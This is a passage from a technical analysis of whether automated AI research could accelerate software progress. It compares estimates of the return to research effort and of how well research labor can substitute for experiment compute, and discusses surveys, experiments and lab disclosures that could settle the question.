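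Davidson and Houlden give r a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They spread the probability evenly over this range on a log scale, so the chance that r exceeds 1 is a little under 60%. Their median corresponds to λ = 0.6, β = 0.25 and an elasticity of research effort to labor of 0.5. The return to labor and experiment compute together is λ/β, or 2.4. Multiplying this by 0.5 gives 1.2, the return when only labor grows.

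The step for experiment compute looks too small given that elasticity of 0.5. If compute had been growing as fast as the research staff, each would have contributed half of the growth in effort, so freezing compute should halve r, from 4 to 2. Forethought defends the smaller cut by arguing that the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. In its view, these runs grew as chips became more plentiful, so companies could never run many more such experiments than before. It also thinks post-training depends less on experiments.

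Language models may also need a larger reduction for hardware scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and colleagues' work for efficiency growth of 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x at the frontier. In logarithms, the first rate is about 0.44 times the second, compared with 9/16, or 0.56, for image recognition. Gundlach and colleagues' revised totals make the ratio lower still. If we multiply r by 0.44 for hardware scale and still reduce it by three tenths for experiment compute, the median is about 0.9. If we keep 9/16 for hardware scale but halve r for experiment compute, the median is about 0.8. Both changes together make it about 0.6. The claim that r is probably above 1 therefore depends on adjustments for which there is little evidence.

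### Estimates for language models

None of the estimates so far uses data on language models, which now matter most. Ho and Whitfill supplied two in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). In the first, they counted papers in OpenAlex, a database of research publications, that were tagged with both natural language processing and deep learning. They did the same for computer vision and reinforcement learning, and used the Bayesian method for all three. (Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of different authors.)

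Chan and colleagues' central estimates for three fields ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest was for language models, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields were 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

The second estimate uses OpenAI's staff and spending from 2022 to 2025. In logarithms, staff grew by 0.85 a year (2.3x) and compute by 1.3 (3.7x). Ho and Whitfill put compute's share of research spending at about 0.67. The low end of their range, 0.59, comes from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries. Research effort then grew by

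0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

a year. With algorithmic efficiency growing by 1.1 a year, or 3x, r is 0.96. The spending shares hardly matter here, because staff and compute grew at fairly similar rates. Over the whole range of shares that Ho and Whitfill consider, from 0.59 to 0.75, r only moves between 0.99 and 0.93.

Cunningham and colleagues get almost the same answer with rounder numbers. They assume that staff, chips and algorithmic efficiency each grow about 3x a year, which gives an r of 1.

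The difference between 1.9 and 0.96 comes entirely from how Ho and Whitfill measured effort, since efficiency grows 3x a year in both. Part of the difference depends on whether chips count as effort. Dividing by the growth of OpenAI's staff alone would give 1.3. An analyst who counts only people credits them with progress that came from running more experiments, and so overestimates what more people could do without more chips.

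For a fixed stock of chips, Ho and Whitfill multiply r by labor's share, which is one third, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 1. This lowers the estimate from OpenAI's data to 0.32 and the estimate from papers to 0.63. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 is meant to measure the same thing, and much of the gap comes from the value they place on smarter AI and post-training. Their first two steps multiply r by 2.9 in total, which would raise 0.32 to 0.93.

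Ho and Whitfill doubt that anyone knows which way such a correction should go. Greater intelligence may be worth far more in research than extra copies, which would raise r. But if r is supposed to measure growth in intelligence, it may be lower, because intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute.

### How fast effort has grown

Published figures on effort cover a wide range. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier labs grew 2x to 3x a year between 2023 and 2025, though total staff includes many people who do no research. They also cite estimates that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3x a year.

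The growth rates of papers and authors can be calculated from the estimates of r and the rate of efficiency growth. For computer vision, an r of 1.4 with efficiency doubling every nine months implies that the number of authors doubled about every 13 months, or grew 1.9x a year. For language models, an r of 1.9 with efficiency tripling every year implies that the number of papers grew about 1.8x a year. These rates are approximate because Bayesian estimates also depend on prior assumptions.

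Ho and Whitfill think all of these counts are probably too narrow. Language models such as the transformer use residual connections, shortcuts that carry information past some of a network's layers. This idea owes a lot to work in computer vision, which a count of language papers leaves out. But including all computer vision papers would add many unrelated to language models. Counts of lab staff have the same problem, because OpenAI's researchers often build on academic work, and nobody knows how much compute academics had over the years.

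Labs also grow partly by hiring people who were already doing useful research elsewhere, which raises the lab's headcount but not the number of researchers in the world. A broader count would therefore grow more slowly, perhaps much more slowly, and r would be higher. Ho and Whitfill mention an argument for the narrow count, that ideas from outside the big companies may be less useful because nobody knows whether they work at the largest scale.

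The table shows how much depends on this. The 20% growth rate illustrates what a broad count might show, and nobody has measured it.

| Yearly rise in A | Effort grows 1.2x a year (whole field, illustrative) | Effort grows 1.8x a year (papers on language models) | Effort grows 3x a year (lab staff and chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 3x | 6.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 6x | 9.8 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
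| 10x | 12.6 | 3.9 | 2.1 |

The estimates of r near 1 also combine different periods. The figure of 3x a year for algorithms comes from models published between 2012 and 2023, while the figures for lab staff and chips cover the years since 2022. If effort grew more slowly before the boom, r was higher than 1 in the earlier period. If algorithms have improved faster since 2023, as estimates that include post-training suggest, r is higher in the recent period too. The lab-based estimates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high as measures of the return to staff and chips together, though they may still be too high for a company whose chips are fixed.

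### One average growth rate

Except for chess, all of these estimates use a single average growth rate for efficiency. This assumes steady progress, and Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for that quite weak. For example, progress may have accelerated with models that reason at length before answering.

An average also determines only the ratio of λ to β, not their separate values, so a λ of 0.6 with a β of 0.4 fits as well as a λ of 1.5 with a β of 1. The Bayesian method still gives separate values, but these depend heavily on the analyst's starting assumptions. Across Ho and Whitfill's three fields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes discoveries arrive 2.6 times as fast, although duplicated work should make them arrive less than twice as fast. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio is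 more reliable than either value alone.

The ratio determines whether progress would speed up or slow down, but how quickly that happens depends on λ and β separately. Chan and colleagues use the averages of 1.40 and 1.01 to calculate how soon an acceleration would become dramatic, so their result depends on a λ that few economists would accept.

### Software progress that needed more chips

Chips and algorithms improved together over the period the estimates cover. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically progressed at similar speeds, and one explanation is that better hardware lets researchers explore more complex ideas. Chan and colleagues think that because the two improved together, the estimates of r are too high for a world with fixed compute. Some apparent software progress appeared only because training runs grew. The transformer, for example, saves far more compute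 in large runs than in small ones.

Weighting by spending shares corrects for only part of this. It accounts for the chips used in experiments, but algorithms whose full benefit appears only in larger training runs still raise measured efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which better algorithms improve AI only while there is enough training compute to use them. Then r could be well above 1 in the historical data, but progress would still stop soon after the supply of new chips stopped.

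Forethought replies that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips supports more experiments each year. If researchers learn to train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, for example, anyone with a laptop can run experiments on that scale. This helps only if experiments don't have to grow along with the most advanced models. Researchers can also learn from small runs. OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. And with plenty of AI labor, a company could design each experiment more carefully, catch errors before it starts, and stop it once the answer is clear.

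Another reply, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they knew that larger training runs were coming. They had little reason to look for methods that save compute in small runs. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers or AI systems would have more reason to look for them, and might find improvements that nobody has looked for yet. The record of the past decade would then underestimate what is possible with fixed hardware. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that such improvements exist in large numbers.

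### Beyond the range of the data

Ho and Whitfill's broadest objection is that economists designed the idea production function for whole economies, where researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year. Applying it to automated AI research requires assuming that it still holds when effort grows by factors of thousands. The equation doesn't limit how much work can happen at once, so it implies that infinitely many researchers could make infinite progress almost immediately. In reality, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which the current level of software limits how much extra effort can achieve, but Ho and Whitfill note that its parameters are even harder to estimate.

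An r measured on people may not apply to AI. Cunningham and colleagues use past human research to predict the returns to AI research, which assumes that ideas run out in the same way for every kind of effort. A METR experiment they report casts doubt on this assumption. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model in the NanoGPT speedrun, where human contributors' labor costs an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of improvement. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human labor kept producing gains.

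One explanation is that the agents quickly use up the easy improvements and can't find the harder ones. If that were true of AI research in general, a company could have an r above 1 for its human staff and still see little lasting benefit from adding more copies of the same AI. However, each run in the experiment used a fixed model, whereas the argument for acceleration assumes that models improve as the research proceeds. A better model may find improvements that the previous one could not, no matter how much effort it spent.

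## Estimating whether labor can replace compute

Ho and Whitfill estimated the return to research for a lab that gets no new chips by multiplying r by one third, labor's share of research spending. Both this calculation and Redwood Research's formula for turning uplift into faster progress assume that the elasticity of substitution between research labor and experiment compute, σ, equals 1. Economists have made only a few estimates of σ for AI research, ranging from about zero to about 2.8.

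### The formula and what σ does in it

The usual way to combine two inputs is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

R = [γ·E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

R is research effort, E is experiment compute, L is research labor, and γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. The general formula is undefined at σ = 1, where it is replaced by its limit, R = E^γ·L^(1−γ). Doubling both E and L doubles R for any value of σ.

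The table shows how R changes when only a lab's labor changes. The lab's labor, compute and research effort today are all set to 1, and γ is set to 2/3, which is close to compute's share of OpenAI's research spending.

| Research labor | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Twice as much | 1.30 | 1.26 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 100 times as much | 16 | 4.6 | 1.49 | 1.00 |

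Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. At σ = 0.5, a hundred times the labor raises the lab's output by 49%, and further hiring could never raise the gain above 50%. At σ = 2, output keeps growing without limit as the lab adds labor.

For small changes, σ hardly matters. Halving the staff reduces this lab's research effort by between 19% and 25% for any σ from 2 down to 0.5. Two researchers could therefore give almost the same answer to AI Impacts' halving question and disagree completely about what a million AI researchers would achieve. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration today depends only on today's elasticities, which someone might measure without knowing the whole function. σ controls how fast those elasticities fall once labor outgrows compute.

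### Reading σ from prices

Nobody observes R, so economists look at how labs respond to prices. For a lab that keeps its costs as low as possible, with w for the wage and p for the price of compute, the CES formula gives

ln(E/L) = σ·ln(w/p) + σ·ln(γ/(1−γ))

The last term is a constant, so if we plot the log of compute per researcher against the log of the wage relative to the price of compute, the slope is σ.

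Suppose the price of compute halves while wages stay the same. At σ = 2, the lab uses four times as much compute per researcher, and its compute bill doubles relative to its wage bill. At σ = 1, compute per researcher doubles and the ratio of the two bills stays the same. At σ = 0.5, compute per researcher rises only 41%, so the compute bill falls by 29% relative to wages. In this last case the lab saves most of the price cut, because extra chips are of little use without extra people to run experiments on them.

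### Four labs, 2014 to 2024

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) applies this method to DeepMind (2014–2024), OpenAI (2016–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). It reports 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, but the listed years add up to 25.

They had to piece most of the data together:

- **Labor** is total headcount from PitchBook, a business data company, which doesn't separate researchers from sales or operations staff.
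- **Training compute** is the sum of Epoch AI's estimates for the models a lab released that year. If a lab released no major model, they carried over the previous year's figure.
- **Research compute** is one third of training compute, for every lab in every year, because the news site The Information reported that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024.
- **Wages** come from company accounts for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. The rest comes from job postings, salary websites and news reports.
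- **The price of compute** is the rental price of the chips each lab was probably using, per unit of computation.

Over this period compute became far cheaper relative to staff, and compute per employee rose by even more. The regression gives σ = 2.58, so labor and compute look like strong substitutes. The 95% range, allowing for errors in the data, is about 1.3 to 3.9.

In Whitfill and Wu's first version, a petaflop of research compute is as useful in 2024 as it was in 2014. Their second version assumes that researchers have to test ideas on models close to the size of the best ones, so each useful experiment gets bigger as the frontier advances. It therefore replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, which is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. Training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, and the price of a near-frontier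 experiment rose faster than wages. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as buyers do when one input is hard to substitute for another. This version's estimate of σ is −0.10, with a 95% range from about −0.9 to 0.7. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labor is worthless without extra experiments.

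Several checks left the second result close to zero or below it, while the first moved around more.

| Version of the analysis | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to isolate price effects | 2.77 | 0.13 |

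The last row addresses the possibility that AI researchers became more productive, which might raise both their pay and their use of compute and would look like substitution in a regression. Wages for skilled workers in the lab's home region affect what it has to pay but shouldn't otherwise affect how it does research, so Whitfill and Wu used them to isolate the part of the price change that came from outside the lab.

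The paper describes the results of its checks as qualitatively similar throughout. The exception is the estimate of 0.89, which is slightly below 1, where labor and compute are complements, though the data can't rule out a value slightly above 1. The method estimates σ from the response to the price of compute, so the estimate is too high if the true price fell faster than the recorded one. That price is hard to record because labs rented different chips at different discounts, and a chip-hour in 2024 ran better software than one in 2014.

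### Which version to believe

The two versions disagree about whether research needs more compute as frontier models grow. Cunningham and colleagues list this as an open question and consider Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. If the first version were right, adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimate of σ. The estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero, which Whitfill and Wu count as evidence against the first version.

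The test is weaker than it looks because research compute is always a third of training compute in this dataset, so training compute appears on both sides of the second regression. Any error in training compute also appears on both sides. This would make training compute seem to explain compute per employee even if it had no real influence, and part of the effect of prices would be wrongly attributed to it. The second version explains 98% of the variation, but this close fit is due in good part to the same overlap.

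The fixed ratio also means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data. With training compute held constant, compute per employee can differ only because headcount differs. The estimate near zero therefore shows only that, for a given size of training run, headcounts barely responded to relative prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that if the ratio has changed a lot over time, the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

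Both versions assume that labs could buy the mix of labor and compute they wanted, as does the method of weighting inputs by spending shares. This assumption is least likely to hold for 2023 and 2024, when labs were growing fastest.

### How much compute goes to experiments

The ratio of one third also conflicts with later evidence. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Press reports put training at $3 billion and research at $1 billion, but said the research cost was spread over "multiple years" in the accounts. Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and doubled the research figure to $2 billion. Because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research, Epoch AI combined the two and asked how much of the total went into the final training runs of released models.

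The largest of these runs produced GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed it used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low figures gives about $130 million, and multiplying the high ones gives about $1.2 billion, which is less than a quarter of the total. The central estimate for all the final runs was around $500 million, or about 10% of the total. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

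*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found the same pattern at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

By this count, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development compute as on final runs. Whitfill and Wu had assumed it spent a third as much, a 27-fold difference. The gap in actual computation is probably smaller, since chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. An error of the same factor every year, however large, wouldn't affect σ, because it would change only the constant in the regression. But if compute for experiments grew faster than compute for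 final runs between 2014 and 2024, both estimates of σ are wrong, and there is no record of the ratio in earlier years to check this.

A large share for experiments shows that labs think experiments are worth paying for at the current mix of staff and chips. It doesn't prove that compute is the bottleneck, though people sometimes read it that way. A lab that spends two thirds of its research budget on compute could have any value of σ, as in the first table, where γ was 2/3 in every column.

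Denain and Wu's comparison bears on whether anything can replace experiments. A company that follows the leaders can read their papers, train on their models' answers, or know that something is possible because they have done it. It should therefore need fewer experiments and spend a larger fraction on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's fraction depends on one family of video models whose training cost is very uncertain. Without those models, it falls to about 12%.

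### An earlier estimate from computer vision

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, fitted a production function to individual research papers without using prices. They collected 151 computer vision models published between 2012 and 2021, along with the compute used to train each one. They measured progress as each model's gain in accuracy over the baseline models other researchers were using at the time. To measure each team's skill, they trained a neural network on the publication records of machine learning authors to predict how many citations a paper would receive and the quality of the journal or conference that would publish it.

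In the combined data for two tasks, recognizing images and locating objects in them, 1% more compute was associated with 0.15% to 0.18% more progress, and 1% more human skill with 0.28% to 0.30% more. Such elasticities imply that a cost-minimizing lab would spend between 29% and 44% of its budget on compute, depending on the task and the exact equation. In most fields of American academic science and engineering, equipment accounts for less than 20% of spending.

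These shares depend on the assumption that σ = 1, which Besiroglu and colleagues also tested. They gave the equation an extra term that grows with the imbalance between skill and compute. If the two are complements, unbalanced teams should do worse than the simple formula predicts. The estimates of σ cluster tightly around 1 and are slightly above it for the tasks with the most data.

This evidence is direct, unlike evidence from budgets, but it has its own gaps. The added term comes from an approximation that works best when σ is near 1, so the method is better at confirming a value near 1 than at detecting one far from it. The skill measure has no natural unit. The compute figure covers only the training of the published model and omits the failed experiments before it, which account for most of the compute used at a modern lab.

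OpenAI spent around 60% of its 2024 research budget on compute, well above the 29% to 44% for computer vision in the previous decade, and compute became much cheaper in between. A share that rises as the price falls roughly suggests that σ is above 1. But the computer vision figures come from academic papers and the OpenAI figure from a company budget, which are very different sources. The share may also have risen because frontier experiments got bigger, which is the issue on which Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ.

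### Getting more from the same chips

Forethought's interviewees expected the wait for experiments to be the main limit on a company with abundant labor. There are several ways in which labor might shorten it, and Whitfill and Wu's second version helps to sort them. In it, the number of useful experiments is

x × research compute ÷ compute of a frontier training run

where x is the gain from learning on a smaller scale. If a test at a thousandth of frontier size tells researchers as much as a full-size one, x is 1,000.

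Small experiments are already normal practice. If x stays at 1,000, it makes every lab more productive by a fixed factor but doesn't change σ. The limit recedes only if x keeps rising, for example because AI researchers get better at predicting large runs from tiny ones. Each doubling of x then has the same effect as doubling research compute. Such predictions are harder for methods like the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale.

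Planning experiments better can increase a lab's output only up to a limit. If one experiment in ten leads to an improvement, a lab with perfect foresight would run only the successful ones and find ten times as many improvements with the same chips. Better judgment could not raise output further unless it also led to more valuable ideas.

Forethought points out that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. This has no effect in this formula if the lab uses the savings to train a more capable frontier model whose experiments need just as much compute as before. But if the lab keeps testing ideas on models of today's capability, doubling efficiency lets the same chips support twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Both inputs then grow together, so a low σ no longer stops progress.

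This is probably the best reply to the claim that a fixed stock of chips rules out acceleration, if the older models stay informative. But efficiency may improve at different rates for running AI researchers and for training experimental models. If σ is below 1, the slower of the two determines the rate of progress.

Whitfill and Wu also treat all labor as alike. A lab in 2020 could hire more people, but it couldn't hire anyone who thought 30 times as fast or was far more able than the best researchers alive. Much better researchers may be a good substitute for chips even if more copies of the same researcher are a poor one, and data on human hiring can't show whether this is true. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the amount of AI labor from its ability, with one parameter for how much AI research a given amount of compute supports and another for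 how quickly AI takes over tasks that previously only people could do. It leaves modeling the full role of compute, including its use in experiments, to future research.

### Three questions for a manager

Because the record is so poor, the next best source may be research managers' answers to three questions that Cunningham and colleagues suggest, about doubling researchers alone, compute alone, and both. Three answers are just enough to find λ, σ and γ.

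A hypothetical manager says that discoveries would come 1.25 times as fast with twice the researchers, 1.35 times as fast with twice the compute, and 1.9 times as fast with twice as much of both. The speed of discovery is proportional to R^λ.

1. Doubling both inputs doubles R. Therefore 2^λ = 1.9, and λ = ln 1.9 ÷ ln 2 = 0.93.
2. Raising the other two answers to the power 1/λ gives the change in research effort itself. Twice the researchers multiply R by 1.272, and twice the compute multiplies it by 1.383.
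3. Write s for (σ−1)/σ. The CES formula then says that 1.272^s = γ + (1−γ)·2^s and that 1.383^s = γ·2^s + (1−γ).
4. Adding the two equations removes γ and leaves 1.272^s + 1.383^s = 1 + 2^s. Apart from s = 0, which always works and carries no information, the solution is s ≈ −1.11.
5. Since σ = 1/(1−s), σ is about 0.47. Putting s back into the first equation gives γ ≈ 0.56.

If σ were 1, the joint gain would be the product of the two separate gains, 1.25 × 1.35 ≈ 1.69. This manager estimated the joint gain at 1.9, which is higher, so the inputs are complements and σ is below 1.

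The numbers have strong implications that the manager may not have noticed. At present, 1% more researchers would speed up discovery by 0.40%. After a tenfold increase in staff with no new chips, another 1% would add only 0.05%, and an unlimited number of researchers would make discoveries arrive only 1.6 times as fast as today. A good interviewer would read these figures back to the manager and ask whether they sound right. The interviewer can also check the answers against the lab's budget. With γ at 0.56, the lab should be spending about 56% of its research money on compute. If it actually spends 80%, either the manager or the lab is mistaken, or the lab can't hire the people it wants.

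The method is very sensitive to small differences in the third answer. In this table the first two answers stay at 1.25 and 1.35.

| Speed with both doubled | λ | σ | Implied speed with ten times the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | 0.68 | 3.1 | 2.6x |
| 1.7x | 0.77 | 0.93 | 2.0x |
| 1.9x | 0.93 | 0.47 | 1.5x |

People round their guesses, and few could say with confidence whether doubling everything would give 1.6 or 1.9 times the progress. Adding a fourth question about ten times the researchers would help a great deal. That scenario is harder to imagine, but the answers depend much more on σ, as the clear differences between the three rows in the last column show.

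As with the halving questions, the wording matters. "More progress" has to mean a faster pace of discovery starting from today's algorithms, after the new people have settled in. A manager who thinks about the next five years will also allow for ideas running out, and the third answer will then no longer give λ. "Compute" has to mean chips for experiments, not a bigger final training run, and "researchers" has to mean people as good as the present ones. Managers also compete internally for staff and chips, and may overstate the value of whichever they are short of. But the survey costs almost nothing, and a few dozen managers at several labs could answer it in an afternoon.

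### Randomizing labor and compute

The alternative is to change the inputs and measure the results. Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomized experiment to do this, which they acknowledge would be expensive. The simplest version has four groups of teams: one with normal resources, one with twice the people, one with twice the compute, and one with both.

Doubling inputs is too small a change to detect the effect reliably. In the invented example, the evidence for σ below 1 is that the joint gain of 1.9 exceeds 1.69, a difference of about 12%. If output typically varies by a factor of about 1.65 between teams with the same resources, detecting that difference reliably would take more than 500 teams in each group, and no lab has 2,000 comparable research teams. With tenfold changes, the same formula predicts a far larger effect, and fewer than ten teams per group would be enough. Cutting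 a team's inputs to a tenth would be as informative as multiplying them by ten, and would cost less.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a less costly version of the experiment that uses AI agents as the labor. This also removes most of the statistical problem, because an experimenter can give the same research task to hundreds of identical agents and vary separately how long they may think and how much compute they may use for test runs. The result would describe AI labor instead of human labor, but AI labor is what a company would add in a software-only acceleration. The main difficulty is finding tasks that resemble real research. METR's agents made quick early gains on the NanoGPT speedrun and then nearly stopped improving, and an estimate of σ from such a task might reflect the agents' limits more than the value of experiments.

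Ho and Whitfill propose an experiment that varies only compute, giving researchers random budgets and recording how much they innovate. If the budgets span a wide enough range, the results also provide some evidence about σ. If a log-log plot of progress against compute is a straight line, σ is close to 1. If the line flattens as budgets grow, researchers have become the scarce input and σ is below 1.

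They would also like to see how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. This would measure x directly, and so help decide between Whitfill and Wu's two versions, but it requires at least some runs at full size, which only a handful of companies can afford. The history of discoveries would be a cheaper source of evidence. If most came from labs rich in compute, compute is probably the tighter limit, whereas talent probably is if the same few people keep making them wherever they work.

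Conversations between teams can also skew any experiment inside a lab. A team with little compute can learn from the results of a team with plenty, which makes compute look less important than it is.

### What labs could publish

Better data would improve the price method at little cost. If a lab published its yearly spending on research staff and on experiment compute, anyone could calculate

σ = 1 + change in ln(compute spending ÷ labor spending) ÷ change in ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

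For example, if the price of compute halved relative to wages and the ratio of compute spending to labor spending rose from 1.0 to 1.4, σ would be about 1.5. Spending data from labs would replace the assumed ratio of one third, the weakest part of Whitfill and Wu's data, with real figures. Settling whether experiments must grow with the frontier would also require labs to report the size of their experiments.

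Cunningham and colleagues want labs to report experiment compute by type of research and by year, staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers and senior people from junior ones, and spending on running AI systems for research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose similar measures, including the number of researchers, the distribution of compute across research activities, and compute's share of research spending. They consider all three relatively straightforward for companies to track.

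They want to watch compute's share for a different purpose, since a rise could mean that AI is taking over researchers' work. This points to a problem with the formula above, because an economist who saw only total compute might read the same rise as a sign that experiments are easy to substitute for people. To distinguish these explanations, a lab has to report the compute that runs AI researchers separately from the compute that runs their experiments.

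Denain and Wu say stock market listings have been the best source so far, and they expect more from the larger American companies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives Anthropic's total for the first half of 2026, but the total doesn't show how much went to research. Companies may regard the breakdown as a trade secret because competitors could use it to see where they expect progress to come from. For this reason, Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting of how compute is distributed and its share of spending, and perhaps publish only industry-wide figures. An industry average would hide differences between labs, but a few years of averages would still show whether compute's share rises or falls as chips get cheaper.

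## Putting the answers and the estimates in the same units

Survey respondents gave percentages of lost progress, while economists estimate elasticities and growth rates. A convenient common unit is the share of a decade's doublings that would be missing. If effective compute doubled 34 times and would have doubled only 31 times with less of some input, the loss is 9%. If progress is steady, that equals about 11 months of progress. Nobody knows whether the respondents counted progress this way, and much of the apparent disagreement depends on whether they did.

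### From a lost percentage to an elasticity

The simplest conversion assumes that progress is proportional to researcher effort raised to the power λ. Half the effort then leaves 0.5^λ of the progress, so

λ = ln(1 − loss) / ln(0.5)

AI Impacts found a median loss of 30% in 2016, which gives λ = 0.51. The 2022 median of 25% gives 0.42. Both values are close to the exponent of 0.55 that Redwood Research uses for labor in algorithmic research, and both fall well inside the range of 0.3 to 0.7 that it considers plausible.

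The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the simple conversion gives the immediate effect of halving the number of researchers, while the survey question covers ten years. Over that time, a smaller field recovers part of the loss because it has easier ideas left to find.

### Ten years with half the effort

The idea production function shows how much the field recovers. If research effort grows at a logarithmic rate n and the field starts in balanced growth, algorithmic efficiency grows at the constant rate λn/β.

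1. Multiplying both sides of dA/dt = θ·R^λ·A^(1−β) by β·A^(β−1) gives a simpler equation, d(A^β)/dt = βθ·R^λ.
2. With R = R₀·e^(nt), adding up the right side over T years gives A(T)^β = A₀^β + βθ·R₀^λ·(e^(λnT) − 1)/(λn).
3. Balanced growth means that βθ·R₀^λ/(λn) equals A₀^β. In the real field, therefore, (A(T)/A₀)^β = e^(λnT).
4. Halving effort throughout multiplies R^λ by 2^(−λ). In the smaller field, (A(T)/A₀)^β = 1 + 2^(−λ)·(e^(λnT) − 1).
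5. Taking logarithms turns both results into amounts of progress, each divided by β. Dividing the smaller amount by the larger removes β, which leaves

loss = 1 − ln[1 + 2^(−λ)·(e^(λnT) − 1)] / (λnT)

For example, if λ = 0.5 and effort grows 20% a year for ten years, then n is 0.182 and e^(λnT) is 2.49. The corresponding figure for the smaller field is 2.05. The ratio ln 2.05 / ln 2.49 is 0.79, so the loss is 21%.

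The table shows the loss over ten years for several growth rates of effort. The 7% rate is roughly how fast US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew, and 20% is an illustrative figure for a broadly defined field. The 1.8x rate is the growth of papers on language models, and 3x is the recent growth of staff and chips at the leading labs.

| Yearly growth of effort | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
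|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 29% | 50% |
| 7% | 15% | 26% | 42% |
| 20% | 13% | 21% | 30% |
| 80% (1.8x) | 9% | 11% | 12% |
| 200% (3x) | 6% | 6% | 6% |

The top row is the same as the simple conversion. In the bottom row λ hardly matters, because a field with half the effort soon settles behind the real one by the time effort takes to double. When effort triples every year, that lag is 7.6 months, or 6% of a decade.

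We can also run the formula backward. If effort grew 20% a year, the answers of 25% and 30% imply that λ is about 0.68 and 1.0, well above the 0.42 and 0.51 from the simple conversion. If effort grew 7% a year, they imply about 0.5 and 0.6. And if effort grew much faster than 28% a year, no λ up to 1 produces a loss of 25%. A respondent who counts doublings and answers 25% must therefore believe that research effort grew fairly slowly, or that twice the researchers make discoveries more than twice as fast. (Even the second belief stops helping once effort grows faster than about 32% a year.)

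The respondents' answers cover decades that ended in 2016 and 2022, and the threefold yearly growth in lab staff and chips comes from later years, so the relevant rows are those for 7% to 1.8x. In those rows, a broad count of effort fits the answers well, while a count of papers implies losses less than half as large.

### What the answers leave open

Because β cancels, we can't infer the return to research, r = λ/β, from the answer of a person who counts doublings. Epoch AI estimated r at 0.83 for the chess program Stockfish and about 0.25 for the US economy. If both had the same λ and the same growth of effort, both would lose the same percentage of their progress if effort were halved. Stockfish would lose more doublings than the economy because it would have gained more at full effort. β cancels only under balanced growth. If the decade begins in the middle of a hiring boom, β affects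 the answer somewhat, but nobody could infer its value from a single percentage.

If respondents compare final levels of efficiency, their answers are evidence about r. In the long run, halving effort leaves efficiency at 2^(−r) times its actual level. Estimated losses of 25% and 30% then imply an r of 0.42 and 0.51, the same values the simple conversion gives for λ. If effort grew only 20% a year, ten years is too short for the full loss to appear, and the same answers imply an r between about 0.5 and 0.9, depending on λ.

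All of these values are below 1, and so below most estimates for AI software. But they depend on the assumption that respondents compared levels. A respondent who counted doublings instead could give the same answers and believe that r is 3.

### Researchers are only part of the input, and algorithms only part of the result

The calculation so far halves all research effort, including experiment compute, and measures only algorithmic progress. The respondents imagined fewer researchers and estimated the effect on AI capabilities as a whole. Both differences lower the estimate.

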